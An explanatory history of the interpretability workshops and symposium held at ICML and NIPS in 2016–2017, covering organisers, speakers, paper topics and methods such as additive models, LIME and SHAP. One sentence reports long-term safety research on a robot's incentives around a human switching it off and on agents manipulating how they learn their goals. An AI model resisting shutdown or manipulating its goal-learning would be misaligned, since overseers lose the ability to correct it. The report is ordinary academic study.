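# Interpretability Workshops at ICML and NIPS, 2016–2017, and Their Links with AI Safety

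## What is interpretability, and what did "safety" mean in 2016?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a machine-learning model has learned or why it gives a particular output. Interest in it grew quickly in the mid-2010s, when deep neural networks became very good at recognising objects and transcribing speech, but even their engineers often could not explain an individual result. In 2016 and 2017, machine learning's two largest conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, called NeurIPS since 2018), hosted four meetings on the subject. The organisers mostly had doctors, judges and other present-day users in mind. Elsewhere at the same conferences, other researchers had begun to present work on keeping much more capable future AI systems under control. Both groups used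 the word "safety", but not always in the same sense.

### Models people can read, and models they cannot

A model in this sense is a function with adjustable parts. It takes in facts about a case, such as an applicant's debts or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction. Training is a search for the version of the function that makes the smallest errors on past cases whose right answers are already on record. With *m* past cases, the search tries to make this quantity small:

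$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *x* stands for the facts of a case, *h(x)* for the model's prediction, *y* for the true answer and *L* for the penalty when *h(x)* and *y* differ. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) pointed out that nothing in the formula rewards a model for being understandable. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, co-organised one of the interpretability workshops later that year.

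A deep neural network has many layers and often millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. An engineer can print out all the weights and redo the arithmetic by hand, but may still not know why the network labelled a particular photograph a husky, because hardly any of the weights correspond to something a person could name. Researchers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens between them.

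Secrecy can make a model opaque, just as complexity can. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) classed deep networks as too complicated for anyone to comprehend, and gave COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, as an example of a secret model. She judged from its documentation that people could understand COMPAS if the company published it. The organisers of the 2016 and 2017 meetings were thinking mainly of complexity.

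Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also printed a complete model of the opposite kind. It predicts whether police will arrest a person again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
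4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are the whole model. A 22-year-old with two priors doesn't meet the first condition but meets the second, so the model predicts arrest. If he had one prior, the last line would apply instead. A defence lawyer could check this in a few seconds and also object that the first rule treats men and women differently.

The list is a trained model, though it looks like something a person could have written by hand. An algorithm called CORELS picked its rules from data on Broward County, Florida. CORELS minimises the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule, which favours short lists. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

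A model's transparency depends largely on its size. A rule list is transparent at four lines but probably not at four thousand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warned that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep decision tree could be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### Two ways to explain a refused loan

Suppose a bank turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why.

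The bank might have used a transparent model, one whose route to an output people can read. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, builds its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice, according to Lipton. Logistic regression multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of repayment:

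$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

FICO's facts include the average age of the applicant's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. If late payments carry a large negative weight and this applicant has five of them, a loan officer can see the reason for the refusal by looking at the model.

The bank might instead have used a deep network and then produced what researchers call a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output made after training, without simplifying the model. One way is to fit a second, simple model to the network's decisions and report the pattern, for instance that the network tends to predict default for people who are behind on their current credit. Another is to search for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The bank could then tell the applicant, for example, that she would have qualified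 with $1,000 less debt.

Post hoc explanation lets the bank keep whatever model predicts best, including one already in use. But the explanation is now produced separately from the decision, so it can be wrong. Rudin points out that a second model that agrees with the network 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%, and the applicant cannot tell which group she is in. Logistic regression avoids this particular problem because the weights that explain the decision are the ones that produced it. People at these meetings argued, among other things, about whether that is worth a possible loss of accuracy, and whether there is any loss.

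Lending was also a practical problem for them. On 7 December 2017, the day NIPS held its symposium on interpretable machine learning, FICO announced a public competition with Google and several universities. Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* reported that the company had released anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000 and asked developers for a more transparent way to predict who would repay.

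### Main conference, workshop and symposium

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while researchers in many other sciences publish mainly in journals. A paper in the main programme of ICML or NIPS therefore matters a good deal to a researcher's career, and it is hard to get one accepted. For the December 2016 meeting, NIPS's *Call for Papers* (2016) set a deadline of 20 May and a limit of eight pages, and excluded work already published elsewhere. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, counted 2,425 submissions and 568 acceptances, a little under one in four. Most papers went to six reviewers, who scored them from 1 to 5 on technical quality, originality, potential impact and clarity.

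This system poses an extra problem for a new subject, because reviewers need a shared idea of what a good paper on it looks like. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability had no formal technical meaning. The technical areas in the NIPS call for papers ranged from brain imaging to game playing and included neither interpretability nor safety. The list was not meant to be exhaustive, so papers on these subjects were allowed, but researchers had to present them as something else or hope for sympathetic reviewers.

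Workshops follow the main conference and are much easier to get into. NIPS (2016) accepted workshop proposals until 18 July, two months after the deadline for papers. It wanted informal meetings on open problems and controversial issues, with at most twelve talks a day, and it favoured organisers who had already signed up their speakers and left time for discussion. Successful organisers got a room, usually for up to 300 people, and four free registrations per day, but had to find any travel money themselves.

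The bar was even lower for authors. Each workshop set its own terms, and ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* (2016) took extended abstracts, demos, work in progress and two-page summaries of papers already in print. Authors could leave their names on their submissions, and accepted papers appeared on the workshop's website but not in ICML's official proceedings. Organisers who wanted a more lasting record could publish their own proceedings. Varshney posted the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) on a public preprint server fifteen days after the event.

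All this makes a workshop an easy place for people interested in a new subject to gather. Three people who think a topic matters can invite the speakers they admire and collect half-finished papers without first convincing six anonymous reviewers. For the same reason, the existence of a workshop is weak evidence about what the wider field thinks. The workshop book for NIPS (2016) lists 28 workshops on 9 December alone, including the interpretability workshop.

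A symposium is a somewhat better sign, because its theme had to be established and of wider interest than a single workshop's. NIPS (2015) introduced the format as an experiment, with up to three symposia in parallel on the afternoon and evening after the main programme, in space for about 1,200 people. The conference encouraged proposals that grew out of earlier workshops, and interpretability followed roughly that path, with a NIPS workshop in 2016 and a symposium in 2017. The timing may have helped, since NIPS (2017) was particularly keen on symposia about the broader impact of AI on society, and interpretability fitted that theme.

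### Near-term and long-term safety

Varshney defined safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty about harmful events. Risk meant the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty meant that the probabilities are unknown. He counted only serious harms, so he treated safety as paramount in medical diagnosis, prison sentencing and loan approval, where a bad decision can damage a life. He did not treat it as paramount in choosing a video service's compression level, where a mistake only annoys subscribers.

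Interpretable models were his example of inherently safe design, which in engineering means removing a hazard rather than controlling it. An airship builder, for instance, can avoid the danger of sparks by leaving out the hydrogen. In machine learning, the hazard is often an accidental pattern in the training data that will not hold later. A person who can read the model may notice that it relies on such a pattern and remove the pattern from the model before anyone gets hurt. This is part of near-term safety, which deals with harms from systems already in use or close to it.

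Long-term safety research aims to keep much more capable future systems under control and acting as people intend. Some researchers in this area hoped that interpretability would let people inspect such a system's goals. One long-term safety paper at NIPS in 2016 examined what can go wrong when designers give a robot an incentive to comply with a human who wants to switch it off. Another examined the incentive agents have to manipulate the process by which they learn their goals from people.

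Krakovna (2016) mentions both papers in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. She put the interpretability workshop under near-term safety and wrote that a neighbouring workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, "also covered long-term problems". The two workshops took place on the same day. They had also clashed at ICML in June, where *All workshops at a glance* (ICML, 2016) lists one at Microsoft and the other in the Marriott hotel, so people interested in both subjects had to choose one or walk between venues.

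Krakovna's distinction is useful, but it does not divide the technical work cleanly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentioned concerns about the longer-term implications of powerful AI, then argued that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligent machines. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot. One of its five problems was what happens when conditions change after training. For example, habits that suit an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Varshney worried about the same failure in models that diagnose patients or approve loans. A talk on this problem could be motivated by either kind of concern, and its title would not show which.

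From here on, "safety-motivated researcher" therefore means someone who has publicly given concern about advanced AI as a reason for their work. Varshney's paper would not qualify him, because he left open whether machine-learning systems were simply tools or would soon surpass human abilities, and held that they might need safety engineering in either case. This definition misses anyone who kept such concerns private, and someone who meets it may still have come to a workshop to talk about an unrelated topic, such as hospital records.

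Whether these events addressed AI safety by the end of 2017 depends on what the term means. The description of NIPS's 2016 *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems* promised insight into data and better models, and did not mention safety. In 2017, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* aimed to help doctors, judges and executives use predictions safely, and NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning* symposium listed "safe AI" among the related fields, with self-driving cars as the example. Both 2017 descriptions refer to safety, but none of the three explicitly mentions controlling far more capable future systems.

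What did the workshop participants disagree about, given that they all used the word "interpretability" but had not settled its meaning? And did the workshops give safety-motivated researchers a foothold at mainstream conferences, or did those researchers only share some vocabulary with the other participants?

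## Which meetings were held, who ran them and who spoke?

Nine people filled the 15 organiser positions across the four meetings. Been Kim, a computer scientist who was at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence at the time of the first meeting, helped run three of the four. Several speakers also returned, sometimes in another role. In a group this small, a few people's interests could shape a whole programme.

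### New York, 23 June 2016

Kim ran the first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) at ICML with Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney, both of IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center. They justified the workshop in ICML's list of workshops by arguing that advances in large-scale optimisation and Bayesian inference (fitting models by updating probabilities as evidence comes in) had made black-box models possible, and that researchers were starting to use the same advances to build interpretable ones. They wanted to discuss readable models, post hoc explanation and visual analytics (interactive charts for exploring data or a model). They did not mention hospitals, courts or any harm that black-box models might do.

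The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* list five invited speakers: Susan Athey, Rich Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach. Athey is an economist, and Feldman is a psychologist who studies how people learn concepts. Wallach uses machine learning in social science, and Caruana, of Microsoft, builds models for hospitals. Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, was also listed as an organiser of two other workshops that day, in two different hotels. One of them was Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, which also covered long-term safety.

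The proceedings contain 24 papers, among them Lipton's essay on what people mean by interpretability.

### Barcelona, 9 December 2016

Less than six months later, Kim organised another workshop, this time at NIPS with Andrew Gordon Wilson and William Herlands. It was called Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems. The organisers had a different kind of user in mind, and their description emphasised learning something new about the data.

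Their example was a model that forecasts crime. If it forecasts well, a researcher who works out how it does so may learn something about what drives crime, which a city could use to design better policy. If the model turns out to rely on the geometry of earlier clusters of crimes, a statistician can also build that pattern into an even better model. A scientist examining the model wants an explanation that teaches them about the world, unlike a refused loan applicant, who wants to understand the decision.

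NIPS printed a timetable with six invited talks, a poster session and a closing panel on future directions. The speakers' subjects went well beyond scientific discovery:

- Honglak Lee, a deep-learning researcher, gave the first talk.
- Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard presented work with Kim on what people want from interpretability and how to test for it.
- Caruana described readable models that predict pneumonia risk and hospital readmissions.
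- Maya Gupta explained how to build in common sense, for instance that a bigger house should never lower the predicted price if all else is equal.
- Jonathan Pillow talked about finding structure in brain scans.
- Saleema Amershi of Microsoft showed tools for people who build models.

Pillow's talk was probably the closest to what the organisers had advertised. Caruana also talked about discovering surprising patterns in data, but his aim was to find and remove the ones that made a model unfit for use.

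Most authors presented only a poster. The exceptions were the two teams with the best papers, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, and Marina Vidovic and three colleagues. Both teams had worked on ways to score how much each input contributes to a model's prediction. Three weeks later, the blog Nuit Blanche reprinted the workshop's abstracts, of which there were at least 26, in *#NIPS2016* (2016).

### Sydney, 10 August 2017

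WHI returned to ICML in 2017, organised by its three founders and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) lists nine papers, down from 24 the year before. The cost of travelling to Sydney may explain some of the drop. With fewer papers, there was time for a 15-minute talk on each.

The organisers had also rewritten their description of the workshop. On ICML's page, they kept the passage about optimisation and Bayesian inference and added examples of doctors choosing treatments, judges passing sentences and executives deciding whether to buy another company. The organisers wrote that black boxes offered such people "little comfort", and wanted predictions that could be "adopted, trusted, and safely used by decision makers in mission-critical applications".

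The organisers used "safely" loosely in that sentence, seemingly to mean something like "with good reason to rely on it", which applies to decisions in both hospitals and companies. Varshney's 2016 paper had reserved the term for serious harms, whereas a company that buys the wrong competitor mostly loses money. The organisers' ten topics did include some that would interest people worried about more capable systems, such as verifying and debugging models, and interpretability in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

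ICML (2017) lists three invited speakers. David Sontag works on machine learning for medicine, and Pang Wei Koh was a doctoral student at Stanford. Tony Jebara came from Netflix, where he and his colleagues used causal models to plan messages to subscribers, marketing and the promotion of the company's own shows. He wanted interpretability because people at Netflix act on a model's results. A pattern that predicts well can stop holding once somebody acts on it.

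The day ended with a panel discussion in which organisers filled most of the seats. ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017) lists Weller as moderator and Kim, Varshney, Jebara and Bernhard Schölkopf, a German researcher on causality, as panellists. Weller had just presented the last of the nine papers, a survey that included cases where transparency can do harm.

Weller is also the clearest personal link between these meetings and the reliability workshops. He co-organised Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at both conferences in 2016 and again in Sydney, where it no longer clashed with the interpretability workshop because ICML held the two on consecutive days.

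WHI continued after 2017. Weller, Xiang and colleagues announced the fifth workshop in 2020, in *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, and Kim, Varshney and Weller were still among the organisers.

### Long Beach, 7 December 2017

Wilson and Herlands ran the NIPS symposium with three new organisers: Caruana, his Microsoft colleague Patrice Simard, and Jason Yosinski, who was known for visualising what neural networks learn. Kim was not on the team this time.

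The organisers reused much of the previous year's description. They kept the crime example almost word for word and added the one about self-driving cars, whose makers would need ways to understand "their rare but costly mistakes". They listed "safe AI" third among nine related fields for NIPS, after explainable machine learning and causality and ahead of social science. Their call for papers listed "Safe AI and AI Ethics" on a single line.

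Unusually, the call included a request for arguments against interpretability as well as for it. Authors could send two to four pages by 20 October and expect an answer within a week. The proceedings that NIPS participants posted afterwards list 25 papers.

The invited speakers included Schölkopf (NeurIPS, 2017) and Jerry Zhu of the University of Wisconsin–Madison (NeurIPS, 2017). Zhu studies machine teaching, the problem of choosing the examples a model will learn best from. Simard and Amershi worked on a related problem at Microsoft, and the organisers had listed machine teaching as one of their nine fields.

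The programme also included a panel and a formal debate. NIPS's *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017) also had Lipton on it, and Caruana moderated. The panellists had varied backgrounds: Wagstaff worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Saria on medicine at Johns Hopkins University, and Zhou on computer vision. In NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), Yann LeCun (misspelled in the title), who led AI research at Facebook, argued that machine learning does not need interpretability. Two of the debaters were organisers, and one of them also chaired the panel, so the symposium depended on its hosts about as much as the Sydney workshop had.

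### The explainability challenge

The symposium also included NeurIPS's *Explainability challenge introduced* (2017), a slot that launched the credit-scoring competition FICO made public the same day. The organisers hoped the competition would produce new benchmarks, which are shared tests that let researchers compare their methods. Interpretability had no benchmarks that everybody accepted, whereas researchers working on accuracy had plenty.

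FICO promoted the competition again the following spring. FICO (2018) named Berkeley, Oxford, Imperial College, MIT, UC Irvine and the US Department of Defense as its partners. Entrants had to make accurate predictions from FICO's data and explain them.

Judging the explanations was the hard part. According to FICO, the evaluation was based on how useful an explanation was to a data scientist who knew the subject but could not see the model's prediction, and how long that person took to read it. This test is sensible in some ways, because a good explanation should help a reader who hasn't been told the answer, and a short explanation should score higher than an equally useful long one. But someone who has just been refused a loan may need a very different explanation from a data scientist, and this evaluation would not have measured whether it met that need.

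A team from IBM won, and one from New York University came second. The NYU team included two undergraduates, Oscar Gomez and Steffen Holter, who were on a summer research programme at the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*.

FICO gave a separate Recognition Award to Rudin's group at Duke. The competition was designed to encourage explanations, and insideARM, a trade publication for the debt-collection industry, described the task as creating a black box and then explaining it. The Duke team thought explaining black boxes was the wrong task, so they submitted a transparent model. They wrote afterwards that they had replaced the black box rather than explained it.

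### What the papers were about

The papers are a better guide to what participants worked on than the organisers' descriptions, which show whom the organisers hoped to help. The table sorts 60 papers from the three later meetings by main subject, counting each paper once. It covers the first 26 on Nuit Blanche's list for Barcelona, all nine from Sydney and all 25 from Long Beach.

| Main subject | Barcelona 2016 | Sydney 2017 | Long Beach 2017 | Total |
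|---|---|---|---|---|
| General methods and essays | 11 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Readable models (rules, trees, equations and the like) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Images | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Text | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Medicine | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and fairness | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Other applications | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| **Total** | **26** | **9** | **25** | **60** |

The sorting is rough, and another reader would move some of the papers. For example, one Barcelona team tested a hybrid neural network on both text and medical records, and its paper is listed here under general methods.

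Even so, more than half of the papers are about techniques for no particular user. The Sydney organisers' description gives prominence to doctors and judges, but none of the nine papers there is mainly about medicine or law. One does suggest that its method might help to spot dangerous interactions between drugs. A Barcelona paper on choosing treatments opens with doctors and judges, then tests its rules on records of asthma patients. None of the 60 papers is mainly about law, although the papers on bias come close.

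Hardly anyone at these meetings reported on whether a real doctor or judge had made better decisions with an interpretable model. The organisers may still have been sincere about doctors and judges. Machine-learning researchers tend to get more credit for a method that works on many kinds of data than for one that solves a single hospital's problem, and a general method may reach the hospital later.

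The applications varied widely and included websites at risk of hacking, the fuel ratings of chemical compounds, Amazon's product catalogue, diseased plants and the manufacture of drilled holes. In Barcelona, one team measured how much of the past an Atari-playing program used when it chose its next move, and another inferred a robot's goal from its movements. A Sydney paper was an attempt to explain the behaviour of a similar game-playing program. These three deal with systems that act, while nearly all the others deal with systems that classify or predict.

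Images came up less often than one might expect, given that image recognition was deep learning's best-known success. Competition from other workshops is a likely reason. At NIPS in 2017, a separate workshop was about explaining deep networks. Its organisers wrote in NIPS's *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017) that researchers had yet to show that the proposed methods were useful in practice. ICML had a workshop on visualising deep networks in both years, each time on the same day as WHI. ICML's list of invited speakers for the New York workshop included Chris Olah of Google, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that month. That workshop was at the Marriott, while Kim, Malioutov and Varshney held their first workshop at Microsoft's offices.

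## How did the methods presented there work?

Four methods cover much of the range of techniques at these meetings. Caruana's additive models are transparent. LIME and Shapley values are post hoc methods that score the parts of an input, such as the words in a sentence, while influence functions score the examples in the training data. Researchers still use or build on all four in 2026, but they now know much more about when each one gives misleading results.

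### Caruana's additive models

In the mid-1990s, about twenty years before his talk in Barcelona, Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that on one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

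The team never used the networks on patients, because a less accurate but readable rule-learning program had produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the project's doctors about it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients immediately, some of them straight to intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help. This prompt care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

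The rule therefore fit the data but was dangerous to use for deciding who needed a hospital bed. A hospital that followed it might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had made them appear to be at low risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining a network without the asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about patterns nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could change from negative to positive.

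Two decades later, Caruana and five colleagues went back to the data with a more flexible kind of readable model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *p* is the probability of death and *b₀* sets the average risk. Each *f* with one index is a curve that shows how many points a single fact, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score. Each *f* with two indices does the same for a pair of facts, and a doctor can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

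The training has two stages. The algorithm first builds a curve for each feature out of many very small decision trees, each of which splits the feature's range in a few places and adds a small correction. It then ranks every possible pair of features by how much adding it would reduce the remaining errors, and keeps the best few. The pneumonia data had 46 features and so 1,035 possible pairs, of which the final model used ten. A doctor could therefore read the whole model as 56 graphs.

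The scores convert easily to probabilities. A patient with a total score of −2.2 has about a 10% risk of dying. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one extra point raises that patient's risk to about 23%.

The dataset covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The researchers trained on 9,847 of them and tested on the other 4,352. They also used the method to predict which of about 100,000 patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 features for each patient. The table gives the AUC for both tasks. Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees and are black boxes in practice.

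| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The differences are small, but the readable model came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The comparison doesn't include a neural network. Caruana later wrote that the additive model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s project, a weaker standard than the best networks of 2015.

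The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph. Caruana and colleagues described two repairs, deleting the graph or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average prediction about right. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column from the data before training doesn't solve the problem, probably because related facts, such as chronic lung disease, would then absorb part of the pattern. Hospitals had treated nearly all the asthmatics, so neither repair can show how likely an untreated asthmatic is to die, and an expert who redraws the graph is making an educated guess.

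The graphs also revealed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The 1990s rule learner had missed both. This is the best evidence in the case for readable models, because the graphs exposed new problems rather than just showing a known one more clearly. Spotting them still took readers who knew enough medicine to be suspicious. The risk also jumps at about age 67 and again at 86, and the researchers could not say whether the cause was retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or noise.

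Caruana also pointed out that whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. An insurer that wants to know how many patients will survive, given the care they actually get, should leave it in.

The main weakness of additive models is that a clear graph may be only one of several that fit the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared algorithms for training these models and found that equally accurate models could have different or even contradictory curves. Models that relied on only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. The paper found tree-based models, like Caruana's, the most trustworthy. A doctor who sees one graph can't tell that another algorithm would have drawn a different one, and correlated features make this problem worse. The curves also show only association, so a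 falling curve doesn't mean that changing the feature would help the patient.

Caruana's models are now called Explainable Boosting Machines, and they have done well on tabular data. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes their performance as comparable to that of the best boosted trees and adds a method for putting confidence intervals around the curves, which might help with questions like the jump at 86. Other researchers have developed deep-learning versions of additive models. *NODE-GAM* (2021) presents one and cites a user study in which people answered questions about a model more accurately with additive graphs than with SHAP, which developed from the Shapley method that Lundberg and Lee presented in Barcelona.

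### LIME

An additive model needs inputs that mean something on their own, such as a person's age rather than a single pixel. At the New York workshop, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that no short rule list or additive model could accurately classify sentences as positive or negative, because the vocabulary is too large and words such as "not" change the meaning of others. They wanted people to use whatever model worked best and explain it without relying on its internal workings.

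Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), explains one prediction at a time:

1. Describe the input in parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a sentence or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies, for example by deleting words at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
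5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum with only a few terms, to the recorded outputs.

The last step looks for the simple model *g* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z')\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f(z)* is the black box's output for an altered copy, *g(z′)* is the simple model's output for the same copy described in readable parts, *w(z)* is the closeness weight and *Ω(g)* is a penalty for complexity. *MeLIME* (2020) explains that the original software takes *w* from a bell-shaped curve and limits the simple model to *K* terms instead of penalizing complexity gradually. The user sees a short bar chart of words and their weights, or the image patches that mattered most.

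Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on the sentence "This is not bad." One of their models, a neural network, classified the sentence as positive, and LIME gave both "not" and "bad" a positive weight. The weight for "bad" is right for this sentence, though it looks odd, because the network's classification depended on the two words together.

In an invented example, the network gives the full sentence a 0.9 probability of being positive. Without "bad" the probability is 0.4, without "not" it is 0.1, and without either word it is 0.5. If only the copies missing one word are close enough to count, the best fit gives "not" a weight of 0.8 and "bad" a weight of 0.5, which are the drops from deleting each word. If the copy missing both words counts as much as the others, the weights become 0.35 and 0.05, so "bad" goes from important to negligible even though the network hasn't changed.

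So someone has to decide what "close" means, because the data doesn't determine it. The altered copies, such as a sentence with random gaps or a photograph with patches missing, may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's behaviour on them may reveal little about its behaviour on real inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists implausible explanations of this kind among the known failures of both LIME and SHAP.

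Another limit of LIME is that its explanations of similar inputs may disagree, because the same word can affect a flexible model's predictions differently in different sentences. Five months after the New York workshop, LIME's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), wrote in *Nothing Else Matters* that it was unclear whether a user could apply what they learned from one explanation to other inputs. They proposed a successor that gives if-then rules, so that the user knows when an explanation applies.

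### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee's prize-winning Barcelona paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), offered a principled way to choose the weights. It used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The paper treated the features as the participants and the prediction as the proceeds.

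Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 0.1 when neither is known, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.6 with both. Shapley values divide the rise from 0.1 to 0.6 between the features by averaging what each adds over the two possible orders. A adds 0.2 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.3) and 0.4 if it comes second (from 0.2 to 0.6), so its Shapley value is 0.3. B adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.5. Together, the features add 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this extra amount equally.

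With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{P!}\sum_{r}\big[f(B_i^r \cup \{i\}) - f(B_i^r)\big]$$

*P* is the number of features, *r* is one of the *P*! orders, and *B* is the set of features that come before feature *i* in that order. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so Lundberg and Lee defined the output without it as the average output over the values it might take.

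They justified the rule with three conditions. The starting value and the scores must add up to the prediction. Two features that always contribute equally must get equal scores. And if a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are known, its score in the first model must be at least as high. The economist Peyton Young had shown in 1985 that only Shapley values meet all three.

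The "unexpected unity" in the title refers to the finding that several existing methods, including LIME, approximate Shapley values. If LIME fits a weighted sum with no complexity penalty and uses the closeness weights that Lundberg and Lee derived, it gives the Shapley values exactly. For the invented "not bad" numbers above, these are 0.35 and 0.05. The choice of weights changed the results greatly in their tests. On a decision tree with ten features, LIME's usual weights even reversed the direction of some features' effects.

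The connection also helped with estimating the values. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so users normally have to work from a sample. Fitting a weighted sum gave more accurate estimates than averaging over random orders. Lundberg and Lee demonstrated the method on a model with 2,000 trees that predicted whether an American earned over $50,000. They drew each prediction as a row of bars, red for features that raised it and blue for features that lowered it. When they placed the explanations for many people side by side, marital status stood out as the strongest predictor, which suggested that many people had reported a couple's joint income.

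A year later the work was in the main NIPS programme. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought six methods under one framework, called SHAP. SHAP became perhaps the best-known way to explain a prediction, and therefore the main target for people who study how explanations fail.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. When both features are 1, the first gets a SHAP score of 0 and the second gets 0.25, even though the first fixes the output by itself and would be expected to get all the credit.

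The arithmetic behind the score of 0 is correct. With no features known, the average output is 0.75. Learning the first feature at that point raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning the second feature first raises it to 1.25, and learning the first one then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25 that cancels the gain. SHAP scores measure changes in an average, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that a feature is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues want to keep Shapley's rule but apply it to a different quantity, based on which sets of features are enough to guarantee the prediction.

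*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examined whether this matters for two practical questions. The first is whether raising a feature would raise the model's output, which a refused loan applicant needs to know. The second is whether the output depends on a feature at all near the case in hand, which matters when a doctor suspects that a model is reading a watermark on an X-ray. The paper's co-authors included Koh, who had spoken at the workshop in Sydney, and Kim, who had been a workshop organiser.

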